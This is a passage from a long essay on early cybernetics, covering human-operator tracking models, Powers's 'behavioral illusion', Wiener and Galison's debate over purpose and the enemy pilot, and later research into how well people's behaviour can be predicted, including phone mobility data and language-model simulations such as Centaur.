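as a share of the target's variance, before adding the effect of the remnant. With ω_t at 1 and ω_c at 4, this is about 2%. A target that typically strays 100 yards from its average position then leaves a typical error of about 14 yards.

This regularity is a property of the loop formed by person and machine, and it exists because the person adapts to the machine. It is strongest where the task leaves him the least choice. McRuer and Krendel report that a pilot's responses varied considerably from run to run at low frequencies, where the differences did little harm, but stayed within a narrow band around ω_c. They attributed the low-frequency differences to personal "style." When the machine would go out of control if the pilot neglected it, his responses hardly varied.

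Gaines doubted that a change in the fitted rule always means a change in the person. He gave the example of a switch that puts out the same signal however large its input. A straight line fitted to its behaviour makes it seem less sensitive to large inputs, although the switch has not changed. Gaines also described an operator whose machine became more sluggish within a few seconds. The best linear model of the operator would have changed greatly, yet the operator seemed to keep using the same strategy of quick, separate movements. This is a serious objection to reading the fitted rule as a description of what goes on in the pilot's head. It matters less to an aircraft designer, who needs to know whether the pilot and aircraft will be steady together.

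Engineers also knew that a measurement meant to describe the pilot could describe only the machine he was controlling. Suppose the target stands still and only the pilot's own unsteadiness, called the remnant, moves the stick. The machine turns this movement into an output, and the error is that output with its sign reversed. Dividing the stick movement by the error then gives −1/Y_c, where Y_c is the machine's response. McRuer and Krendel thought this was perhaps the most common pitfall in the field. An experimenter can avoid it by moving the target strongly enough to outweigh the remnant.

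### Powers and the "behavioral illusion"

William Powers, a control engineer, thought there was a related mistake in much of experimental psychology. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he argued that when a person is controlling something, an observer who compares the person's actions with outside events will mostly measure the environment while thinking they are measuring the person. He called this a "behavioral illusion."

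A simple linear version shows how it arises. Suppose a person uses a handle to hold a cursor steady on a screen. Let q be the position of the cursor, r the position the person wants it to have, and o the position of the handle. G is how strongly the person responds to a gap between r and q, k is how far the handle moves the cursor, and d is the effect of everything else that moves it, called the disturbance. Then

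o = G(r − q)

q = ko + d

Putting the first equation into the second gives q = kG(r − q) + d, and therefore

q = (kGr + d) / (1 + kG)

Putting this back into the first equation gives

o = G(r − d) / (1 + kG)

If the disturbance rises by one unit, the handle moves G/(1 + kG) units the other way. With G = 100 and k = 1, it moves 0.990 units. If a second person responds twice as strongly, so that G = 200, it moves 0.995 units, a difference the experimenter would probably not notice. If the experimenter instead halves k and G stays at 100, it moves 1.961 units. When kG is large, the movement is close to 1/k, which depends only on how the handle is connected to the cursor.

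Powers gives the example of a bird, with eyes fixed in its head, that turns its head to follow an insect. The angle of the head matches the angle of the insect almost exactly. Any bird that keeps the insect in the centre of its view has to turn its head by that angle, whatever its nerves are like, so a psychologist who inferred a precisely calibrated link between the eye and the neck muscles could be wrong. Similarly, suppose an animal has to press a lever n times for each pellet of food and presses just enough to keep its food supply steady. If n doubles, its rate of pressing has to double, without any change in how the animal works.

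Powers tested the argument on people who had practised the task, using a computer, a screen and a stick. The cursor's position was the sum of the stick's position and a slow random disturbance, which people could detect only through its effect on the cursor. He first asked them to hold the cursor level with a row of dots. In runs of about a minute, the cursor typically strayed by 2% of full scale, and the stick's movements were nearly a mirror image of the disturbance. When he let people choose another position, they held the cursor there just as well.

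He then changed the link between handle and cursor, so the handle moved the cursor less near the centre of its range than near the ends. If the argument was right, a plot of the handle against the disturbance should follow the mathematical inverse of that link. It did, and most people didn't notice any difference in the task. An experimenter who didn't know about the change could easily have mistaken the curve for a law of human behaviour.

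In another experiment the screen showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance. One handle moved all of them, two in one direction and two in the other. Powers asked people to pick one cursor and hold it steady. Because the handle always moved all four, its movements did not make the choice obvious. Powers identified the chosen cursor by calculating how much each one would have moved if the handle had not been opposing its disturbance. The chosen cursor moved far less than that. When he covered it with a strip of cardboard, the person lost control of it, while covering the others made no difference. AI researchers also try to infer people's goals from their behaviour, but Powers had the advantage of knowing every disturbance and being able to add more.

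In these experiments, the correlation between the handle and the disturbance was normally above 0.99, although nobody could see the disturbance directly. The correlation between the handle and the controlled cursor, which people were watching, was normally below 0.1. Powers pointed out that a researcher running a standard experiment would dismiss the cursor as irrelevant to the person's behaviour, and concluded that the basis of experimental psychology fails in such cases.

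The crossover model accounts for the low correlation. In the simple equations above, the handle and cursor would be perfectly correlated, because o depends only on q as long as r stays fixed. But Powers gave people a position control, and in the model a person using a position control adds up the error over time, so the error sets the handle's speed rather than its position. Something that wanders steadily around an average has no overall correlation with its own speed, so with a slow disturbance and a short delay, the correlation between handle and cursor should be close to zero. Powers noted that his data suggested this kind of response. His result is therefore good evidence against the idea that people react to each stimulus in proportion to its size, but not against the engineers' model.

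Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, support Powers's theory and see it as a possible new basis for psychology. They report that Richard Marken replicated the findings with other controlled quantities, such as the distance between objects, and built computer models that closely matched what participants did. They also acknowledge significant objections to the theory, including some from the psychologists Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke. The tracking results are strong and show that the illusion can occur. But they come from tasks with one handle and a goal that people could reach within seconds, so they don't establish how much of psychology the illusion affects.

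### How far the engineering models reach

Powers's narrower complaint was that the engineers told people to keep the error at zero, so r was always zero and dropped out of their models. He accepted that this did no practical harm if the aim was to keep pilots from flying into the ground. But r represents the person's purpose. A pilot who decides to lose height may deliberately hold the artificial horizon off its mark, and in a model that fixes r at zero, this appears as an error.

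Even if Powers is right, researchers can still measure the person when control is loose, because the illusion depends on tight control. With G = 1 and k = 1, the handle moves 0.5 units for each unit of disturbance, and doubling G raises this to 0.667, which is easy to detect. Control is this loose near the crossover frequency, where the loop gain has fallen to about 1 and the crossover model describes the pilot. Powers used slow disturbances, mostly slower than one swing every five seconds, and said that his analysis did not encroach on the engineers' territory.

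Within those limits the models worked well. McRuer and Krendel wrote in 1974 that the basic model was passing from research into routine use. By then engineers had applied such models to aircraft handling, cockpit displays and manual control of the Saturn V rocket. The data behind the model came from well-trained, highly motivated people who gave one task their full attention.

Mulder, Pool and colleagues surveyed the field four decades later in *Manual Control Cybernetics* (2017) and found that its generally accepted models still covered little more than single-loop compensatory tracking. Engineers could predict how a well-trained person would adapt to a new machine in this task, but the task was "only the exception in manual control, and not the rule." A driver can see the road ahead, while the tracking screen shows only the present error. The target's movement also looks random, so people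 can't use what they have learned about its path. These restrictions make people behave more regularly than they do elsewhere, as Bigelow's deliberately difficult task with the moving lights did.

People stop merely reacting to errors once they have practiced and can anticipate the target. In 1960, McRuer and Krendel proposed that people first learn to respond to the target itself, and then to carry out a learned movement with little feedback. In some experiments, people kept tracking a repeating target reasonably accurately after the display went dark. Mulder and colleagues considered the evidence for the second stage mostly indirect, but described more definite results for people who could see the target's path ahead. These people followed the target's slower movements by responding to a point on the path typically 0.6 to 2 seconds ahead, and some also used a nearer point to follow its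 quicker movements.

The survey was more critical of the assumption that a person's way of responding stays the same throughout a measurement. It pointed out that adaptability is often the only reason to keep a human in the loop of an automated system, and that the standard methods average it out. It called for experiments that follow novices as they learn, and others that change the machine while an expert is using it. Gaines cites an early experiment of the second kind, in which Young and colleagues (1964) suddenly changed the machine's sensitivity or reversed the direction of the error. The operators generally adapted within half a second, and the error usually returned to normal one to three seconds after the change, so an average over a long run would hardly show that they had adapted.

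## Did the enemy pilot become cybernetics' model of human purpose?

The engineers who measured gunners and pilots told them what to aim at, while Rosenblueth and colleagues tried to define what it means to have a goal in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They published it in January 1943, the month Wiener's predictor project ended. The seven-page paper has no equations and does not mention pilots or aircraft.

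The three kept to inputs and outputs, and defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. That covers a stone rolling downhill, so they narrowed it with a series of divisions, each of which splits the class that the division above it picks out:

| Division | Behaviour that qualifies | Behaviour that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Active: the object supplies the energy for what it does | A cat running | A stone that someone has thrown |
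| Purposeful: an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal | A torpedo that seeks its target | A roulette wheel, a clock |
| Feedback: signals from the goal guide it along the way | A hand carrying a glass to the mouth | A frog striking at a fly |
| Predictive: it heads for where the goal will be | A cat chasing a mouse | An amoeba, a bloodhound on a trail |

The classification does not depend on whether something is alive. A soaring bird counts as passive because the air supplies the energy and the bird only steers. The three conceded that each division picks out one feature arbitrarily, and that behaviour could equally be sorted into linear and non-linear. They preferred their scheme partly because it singled out prediction.

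### What counts as a purpose

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines an act as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal." The goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For a target-seeking torpedo, that condition is contact with the ship. A clock doesn't qualify, because although it is built for a purpose and its hands move in an orderly way, they don't move towards a final state. A gun doesn't qualify either, since a person can fire it at random as easily as at a target.

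The three admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but they kept the concept of purpose because they thought no one could describe voluntary action without it. They believed physiologists could explain little about voluntary movement because experimenters who stimulate the motor regions of the brain make the muscles move without the person choosing any result.

They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, meaning signals from the goal that restrain movements which would otherwise overshoot it. Even a frog's strike at a fly depends on a signal from the goal, because the frog must see the fly before it strikes, though the strike is over before its eyes could correct it. The three reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour that such signals guide while it is under way. Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had a bad name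 because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. Feedback avoids this problem because the torpedo turns in response to a signal it is already receiving, so the later explosion does not have to cause the turn.

Their evidence about people came from patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Such a patient has no obvious trouble at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. A light-seeking machine that corrects too strongly misses its target in the same way. The three suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The similarity doesn't prove that the patient and the machine fail through the same mechanism, but it gave physiologists a specific hypothesis to test.

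A cat that runs to where the mouse will be makes a first-order prediction, because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower also has to foresee the stone's path. Shooting with a sling or a bow takes a prediction of still higher order. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought that a rat or a dog probably could not make third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this might be one of the gaps between people and other mammals. Like the stone thrower, an anti-aircraft crew has to allow for two paths, those of the aircraft and the shell.

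### Clocks, bricks and a loaded roulette wheel

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the definitions covered nearly everything. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) observed that a perfectly still object would show "behavior" if other things moved around it. He also pointed out that the three never defined "correlation", which he took to mean only some mutual relation between two things.

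That makes it very easy for something to have a goal. Najafi and Galison discuss Taylor's examples of a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, and a brick that falls off a building and kills a passer-by. The clock's last tick comes at the same time as the new year, and the brick ends up in the same place as the passer-by, so each has reached a definite correlation with something else. A roulette wheel was an example of purposelessness in the 1943 paper, and Taylor asked whether adding a lead weight to the rim would give the wheel a purpose.

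Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that a loaded wheel would be purposeful but passive, whereas a guided missile or an anti-aircraft predictor is active. This answer conflicts with the 1943 scheme, in which only active behaviour can be purposeful.

They could have excluded the clock and the brick more easily by asking whether each would adjust if its supposed goal changed. A torpedo turns when the ship turns, but a brick does not follow a passer-by who steps aside, and the clock would not have broken down any later if the new year had come an hour later. Powers later used much the same test when he disturbed a cursor to see whether a person would oppose the disturbance. The frog passes a weaker version of the test, since it cannot correct a strike under way but its aim follows the fly from one strike to the next. The loaded wheel is a harder case because it tends to settle heavy side down wherever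 it starts, as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Here the energy does make a difference, because the torpedo spends its own fuel to respond to a faint signal, while gravity pulls the wheel's weight down without any signal.

Taylor was right about the broad definition. If behaviour counts as purposeful whenever it "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal, an observer can pick the goal after the event. His objection doesn't apply to the narrower class, behaviour controlled by an error signal, because an experimenter can move the goal and see whether the behaviour changes.

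Even the narrower class leaves out some ordinary human purposes. A woman who searches her house for a letter that her brother has burned has a purpose, but the letter no longer exists and can't send her signals. Powers's equations can describe her because they put the goal, r, inside the person. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had deliberately left internal workings out of their account.

In 1943 the three wrote that scientists at present studied machines and organisms by similar methods, and that whether they always should depended on whether anyone found a property that only one group had. Some later descriptions overstate this. Pickering writes that the paper "erased the difference between machines, animals, and, indeed, humans", and the Los Angeles Review of Books says that on its behavioural view machines and animals are "not essentially different at all." Rosenblueth and Wiener did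 make a bolder claim in their reply to Taylor, where they called it "irrelevant" whether machines are or can be like men, and declared that as objects of scientific enquiry humans do not differ from machines. Galison quotes the reply in his 1994 article *The Ontology of the Enemy*, long passages of which appear on the annotation website Hypothesis (2022).

### Galison's path from the pilot to everyone

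In his 1994 article, Galison starts from three wartime pictures of the enemy. Some Allied soldiers saw the Japanese as a subhuman race. A bomber crew saw only a city far below, not the people in it. Wiener saw a cold-blooded opponent, merged with his machine, whose moves a mathematician could model. Galison argues that Wiener modelled the pilot from outside because he had no other access to him. In his account, Wiener then modelled the Allied gunner in the same way, a move Galison calls "a short step," and finally extended the model to all human intention.

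The evidence about the pilot is good but limited, since Wiener had only flight tracks to work from. Galison also says that Wiener treated the pilot as a servomechanism, which would mean giving him a goal and an error to correct. But the ten weights in Wiener's December report represent neither a goal nor an error, and he could have calculated such weights for a drifting balloon. The only person whose corrections Wiener and Bigelow recorded in their own laboratory was an operator steering one light to follow another, which is closer to a gunner's job than a pilot's.

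Galison's evidence about the gunner is that an engineer could analyse his delays together with the flight of the shell. Wiener tells the story in the other order in *Cybernetics*, starting with the gunner. He says that the man who points the gun is part of the fire-control system, so its designers have to know his characteristics. He then adds that the target is "also humanly controlled," and draws his conclusion about feedback and voluntary action in the next paragraph. He wrote this about five years after the work, and the order of his account is weak evidence of the order in which he had the ideas, but it doesn't support the view that his thinking began with the pilot.

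The extension to people in general is the best documented. In 1942 Rosenblueth presented the ideas of the 1943 paper at a New York meeting on inhibition in the nervous system, which the Josiah Macy Foundation sponsored. Warren McCulloch, who studied the organisation of the brain, attended, and in 1946 he arranged with the foundation for a series of conferences on feedback. These brought the engineers and mathematicians together with psychologists and with the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead. Galison also reports that in November 1944 Edwin Boring, a psychologist at Harvard, approached Wiener to see whether other mental functions could be reduced to something measurable from outside. Wiener asked for a list, and Boring gave him 14 properties and later added others, such as generalisation and abstraction.

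A chain of people therefore links the anti-aircraft project to cybernetics. They mainly passed along the idea of feedback, and the 1943 paper suggests that they had the gun crew in mind rather than the pilot. In that paper, a cat predicts a mouse's movements, much as a gun crew predicts a pilot's. The people in the paper's examples, who throw stones and carry glasses of water, are like the cat.

The clock is also a difficulty for Galison's reading of Wiener. Galison told Najafi that, for Wiener, a machine that can predict the pilot's actions has captured the pilot's intention. But few things are easier to predict than a clock, and Wiener and his colleagues denied that it had any purpose. In 1943, at least, they based purpose on the correction of errors, whether or not anyone could predict the result.

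Galison could answer that the pilot and the gunner are interchangeable, since he stresses that a pilot holding a course corrects his errors just as a gunner does. But then Wiener could have reached the same model by studying only his own side. Galison has a better argument for the enemy's importance, which is that the pilot was hidden from the gunners. Behaviourist psychologists before the war had chosen to ignore inner states, whereas gunners had no choice, and this may well have made it seem natural to describe people from the outside. Wiener's earlier work could also have had this effect. Before the war he had worked on the design of electric networks with Yuk Wing Lee, and engineers in that field routinely describe a circuit by its inputs and outputs.

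Galison also draws a parallel with American analysts who had helped choose targets in German industry. After the atomic bombings, they walked through the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and wondered what such a bomb would do to Pittsburgh. American planners then began to see their own cities as targets. This shows that people can come to see themselves the way they see an enemy, but it is not evidence that Wiener did.

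Galison himself doesn't claim that any of this had to happen. In his 1994 article, he rejects the view that cybernetics was "a logically impelled set of beliefs", and in the interview he says that as a historian he would never claim that something couldn't have happened otherwise. His argument is more about what the ideas mean than whether they were inevitable. He thinks the links between cybernetics and weapons "do not so simply melt away" when a later writer borrows its ideas, but he also rejects the view that borrowing one element of a movement means taking on the whole of it. Letters and citations can't establish how closely an idea is still tied to its origin.

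### Engineers, psychiatrists and other beginnings

Mindell places Wiener late in a longer history of control. He follows four groups that worked on control between 1916 and 1940: the US Navy's gunnery bureau and its contractors, the Sperry Gyroscope Company, Bell Telephone Laboratories, and the electrical engineers at MIT who studied power networks. Each had its own idea of what a system was and where the human operator belonged in it. Sperry made aircraft autopilots and anti-aircraft equipment, and had worked on the link between operator and machine for more than two decades before the war. Its engineers came to see operators as "human servomechanisms."

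This is Galison's model of the gunner, and Sperry arrived at it without Wiener's pilot. Mindell shows that the idea was available, though not that Wiener took it from Sperry. He also complains that Wiener rarely cited work on feedback done between a paper by James Clerk Maxwell in the 1860s and the end of the war. Wiener worked on two of the 80 control projects the wartime committee funded. Secrecy helps explain why his version became the famous one. The committee's records stayed classified until the 1970s, and Wiener, who had renounced secret work, could appeal to the public when many of the other researchers could not.

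Wiener and Rosenblueth added an attempt to apply the engineers' methods to physiology. In Mexico in 1946 they detached a thigh muscle in a cat, fixed it to a lever under a known tension, and tapped it to set off clonus, a rhythmic series of contractions. They calculated how fast the muscle should contract, using measurements of how single nerve pulses travel around the circuit and the servo engineers' method for finding how fast an over-corrected machine will swing. The calculation gave 13.9 contractions a second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but mostly stayed between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent, though he and Rosenblueth held back from publishing until they had repeated the work. The method assumes a linear circuit, and the nerves came close to that only when the two men measured the signals on a logarithmic scale. The experiment drew a good deal on the work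 of the engineers in Mindell's history, with no obvious contribution from a model of an enemy pilot.

Pickering argues in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) that British cybernetics grew largely out of psychiatry. Two of its leading figures were Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist, and Grey Walter, who studied the electrical activity of the brain. Ashby published a paper in 1940 that treated adaptive behaviour as a form of stable equilibrium, three years before *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. He therefore reached a similar idea without Wiener's predictor. But British work was also connected to the war. Craik and Tustin both studied men tracking targets, and when Wiener visited Cambridge in 1947 he discussed research there on the human element in control.

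Cybernetics soon became too varied for any single origin to explain. The historian Ronald Kline, in *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), stresses that people in different fields and countries meant different things by the word. Pickering contrasts the brain as cyberneticians saw it, acting on the world through feedback loops, with the reasoning brain that early AI researchers tried to imitate in the 1950s. Both groups nevertheless drew on some of the same wartime research. Galison accepts much of this, and told Najafi that Bateson "is not trying to kill people with torpedoes." The variety is a good argument against treating the pilot as the model for all of cybernetics, but it doesn't settle what the pilot meant to Wiener.

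### Wiener's refusal

After Hiroshima, Wiener wrote in a letter that he was recovering from "an acute attack of conscience." He had seriously considered giving up research because he knew no way to publish his inventions without letting them fall into the wrong hands. Then a research scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a paper Wiener had written for the National Defense Research Committee. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic* published his answer in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels." He wrote that such missiles could only serve to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that "to provide scientific information is not necessarily an innocent act."

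Cao (2025), in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate*, contrasts this refusal with Galison's thesis. Cao argues that Wiener stopped thinking in terms of an enemy, or at least tried to, and drew attention to civilian uses of his theory. The wartime report on prediction was published as an ordinary book in 1949. In a later preface, Wiener presented it as a contribution to the design of communication systems and did not mention weapons.

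Wiener certainly changed what he was willing to work on, but it is less clear that he changed his picture of a person. He made his boldest statement about humans and machines in his reply to Taylor, three years after the letter in *The Atlantic*. He was open about where his ideas came from, and described the anti-aircraft work at length in the introduction to *Cybernetics*. Cao also suggests that publishing the wartime report helped the American state draw attention away from the atomic bomb, but cites no document showing this motive. Galison's 1994 article covers the same crisis of conscience and finds a paradox in it. During the war Wiener looked for wider uses of his ideas because the predictor was so weak, and afterwards he tried to move cybernetics away from the military because he feared its power.

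Wiener did not think that refusing would stop anyone. In *Cybernetics* he wrote that suppressing the new techniques would only leave them to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers." He thought the best he and his colleagues could do was explain the work to the public and confine themselves to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology. He warned American trade union leaders about automatic factories. One or two listened sympathetically, but they were used to disputes over wages and conditions and could do little with the larger question. Some of his friends hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh the harm, but Wiener, writing in 1947, called this "a very slight hope."

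### Why he would not forecast society

Bateson and Mead were among those with higher hopes, and they urged Wiener to devote much of his energy to social and economic problems. He agreed that the problems were urgent and that feedback and communication mattered in societies, but he refused, largely because his statistical methods needed data that societies do not provide.

He wrote that a good statistic of society needs "long runs under essentially constant conditions." His predictor had also needed flight conditions to stay constant. It is of little use to combine steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap, or rubber figures from before and after the rise of the car. More years of data do not help if what they describe has changed. He compared this with a lens, which gains nothing from being wider if the glass is uneven. He therefore thought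 the human sciences were a very poor place to test a new mathematical technique.

Wiener's other objection was that social scientists are too close to the people they study. Astronomers cannot disturb the stars, and physicists disturb individual atoms but usually study the average behaviour of enormous numbers of them. Social scientists live on the same scale of size and time as their subjects and can influence them by studying them. Wiener doubted that any community his anthropologist friends had investigated would ever be quite the same afterwards. He noted that a missionary who writes down a language for the first time may record his own misunderstandings as its rules, and that an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset it. He concluded that social science would never be good to more than "a very few decimal places" and that much would have to be left to narrative historians.

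These passages limit Galison's thesis. Wiener extended the idea of feedback from guns to hands, nerves and societies. He did not extend the predictor in the same way, and he told his friends that their hopes for it were false.

Wiener also did not think people were like the enemy. Galison compares Wiener's enemy to the players in John von Neumann's theory of games, whom Wiener described as "perfectly intelligent, perfectly ruthless operators." On the same page of *Cybernetics*, Wiener called that picture of a person "an abstraction and a perversion of the facts." He thought real markets and elections contain a few knaves and a great many fools, and that a fool's behavior is "as predictable as the struggles of a rat in a maze." The right lies will make a fool buy a brand of cigarettes or vote for a candidate, and the knaves use radio ratings, straw polls and opinion surveys to find out which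 lies work.

This seems to contradict what he said about decimal places, but a cigarette company doesn't need many of them. It can profit from a message that persuades a few more people in a hundred to buy, and it can run a new survey when the old one goes out of date. It also tries to influence who buys, so a forecast alone isn't enough. Wiener took some comfort in thinking that nobody is entirely a fool. He wrote that the average man is quite reasonably intelligent about matters that come to his direct attention, and that people in a small community soon notice a cheat. He worried more about large societies, where a few wealthy owners control newspapers, radio and films, and can protect themselves from public opinion by staying out of sight.

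## How predictable are people, and what happens when they react to the prediction?

Wiener had little data to support either his remark about predictable fools or his doubts about social statistics. Researchers now have phone records, survey answers and laboratory choices from many thousands of people, and how predictable people seem depends heavily on what is being predicted. A forecaster may want to predict the average behaviour of a crowd, the next act of someone whose past behaviour is well documented, or that person's behaviour in a situation nobody has recorded. Predicting one of these well is only weak evidence that the others can be predicted.

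### Phone records and the 93% ceiling

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song et al., 2010) examined three months of billing records from 50,000 mobile phone users. Whenever someone used a phone, the company recorded the nearest tower, which on average served an area of about three square kilometres. Song and colleagues wanted to know how often the best possible algorithm could correctly predict a user's tower in a given hour.

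Song and colleagues measured the uncertainty about each person's location as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a random choice among 64 places has six, because 2⁶ = 64. If a typical user had moved at random among all the places in their record, their entropy would have been about six bits. But people return to the same few places in much the same order. Accounting for this pattern lowered the typical figure to 0.8 bits, equivalent to a random choice among 1.74 places.

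A theorem called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a limit on accuracy. If a person with entropy S moves among N places, the largest possible share of correct forecasts is the Π that solves

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

With N = 64 and Π = 0.93, the right side is about 0.8, which is the typical entropy. So no algorithm could predict such a person correctly more than about 93% of the time. The limit was much the same for people who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres as for people who stayed within ten.

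The 93% figure from Song and colleagues is an upper bound on prediction accuracy, not the score of an algorithm they built. It reflects how much order a record contains, and nobody may know how to exploit all of it. They also tested a simple rule, which predicts that a person will be wherever they have most often been at that hour of the week. It was right about 70% of the time, and about 90% at night, when most people are at home. These scores are a little generous, because the researchers used the same three months of data to identify the favourite places and to test the rule.

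The ceiling is also uncertain. For a typical user, the phone gave no location for about 70% of the hours, so Song and colleagues had to extrapolate the entropy. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that the usual way of estimating entropy tends to overestimate it for short records, which would make the ceiling too low. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) argues that the high ceilings mostly reflect people staying where they are, and puts the limit at about 71% when the measure concerns movement. A forecaster who predicts every minute that a person will be where they were a minute ago will nearly always be right, but will be wrong every time the person leaves, just as a straight-line predictor is wrong when a bomber turns.

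### Life outcomes

Forecasting what will happen to a family over several years is much harder. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers had data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, from a child's birth to age nine. They asked teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Teams could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

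The organisers scored them by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and predictions no better than predicting the average for everyone have an R² of 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Since R² is based on squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than with the average. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome.

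These scores need the opposite caution to the 93%, because they are what the teams achieved and not necessarily the best anyone could do. But the teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and the teams mostly got the same families badly wrong. A better method is therefore unlikely to help much with the same data, though different data might help.

Groups can differ greatly on average even when forecasts for individuals are very poor. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (Breen and Seltzer, 2026) used answers from the 1940 census to predict when about 121,000 American men born in 1910 would die. Men with college degrees lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling, a difference that an insurer with thousands of customers could put to good use. Yet the best model had an R² of 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between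 76 and 82, while the men died at ages from 64 to 95.

### Centaur

Forecasting is easier in laboratory experiments, where people have few options and every choice is recorded. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama trained further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. In those experiments, about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices.

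Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%. At each step it received the instructions and everything the person had done so far, and gave a probability for each possible next choice. The score was the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a geometric mean p of about 64%. Psychologists' models, each designed for a particular kind of experiment, scored 0.56, or about 57%. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

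Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on situations outside its training data. In one, a familiar task about spaceships became a task about magic carpets. In another, people had three options where the closest training experiments had offered two. Centaur beat the psychologists' models on both. It also beat the original Llama on logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately kept out of the training data, but the typical probability rose only from about 15% to 19%.

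This is good evidence that Centaur can predict a new participant's next choice in the kinds of experiment it was trained on and, to some extent, in other kinds. But a model can predict choices well without behaving like a person when it makes the choices itself. Suppose someone chooses the left option 50 times and then the right option 50 times. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if it were used to make the choices, it would never switch.

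Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur by feeding its own choices back to it. In one task, two options paid out 80% and 20% of the time, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. People adapt to such a swap within several trials. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. In a second task, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's average score on this task was close to people's (54.1 points against 52.8), so again a similar average did not mean similar behaviour. In a card-sorting test outside the training data, a simple specialised model beat Centaur at both forecasting and imitation.

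Other critics asked what Centaur's forecasts depend on. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which it did best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four. When they left only the list of past choices, it beat those models on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial regularities, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate choices. It did significantly better with the original text, though, so the rest of the text also helps.

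*Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. That makes it a black box in Wiener's sense. This is not a problem for forecasting while the situation stays the same, but it becomes one when somebody changes the situation, as engineers found when they moved a pilot from one aircraft to another.

### Simulating a particular person

Companies and researchers also want to predict how a specific person would answer a new question. In 2024 Park and colleagues built language-model agents to simulate about 1,000 people, using material that included two-hour interviews. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If a person repeated 80% of their original answers, an agent that matched 68% of those original answers would score 85%.

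That is less impressive than it seems, because a program that knows nothing about the person can also score well. If most people answer a question in much the same way, it can give the average answer for everybody. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found that this method was more accurate than the language models in four datasets, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. They also split every answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. The models' predictions accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in people's deviations.

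Ahn and colleagues checked whether people's answers were too erratic to predict, using a dataset in which the same people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Around 61% of the variation in deviations was stable. Six of those 61 points came from some people generally giving higher answers than others. The rest was specific to the question, as when a person likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-by-question pattern, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

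More information about the person helped a little. In one dataset, the model accounted for 0.1% of the variation with no description of the person, 2.2% with demographic facts, and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys. This predictive power almost vanished when Ahn and colleagues gave each person somebody else's predictions, so the predictions did reflect something about the individual. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1. Newer models exist, but so far the models do not seem to be the main obstacle. Training a model on human answers made its answers almost as varied as people's, but made it worse at predicting who would give which answer.

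Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* by reconstructing 12 behavioural studies. Their simulated participants could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also found that many models' responses to personality questionnaires stayed close to what one would expect of people in general, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

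The best guide to what a known person will do is usually what they did last time in the same situation. If a commuter has caught the 8.05 train every day for a year, it is easy to predict which train she will catch tomorrow, but that record would be little help in predicting what food she likes.

### Two devils

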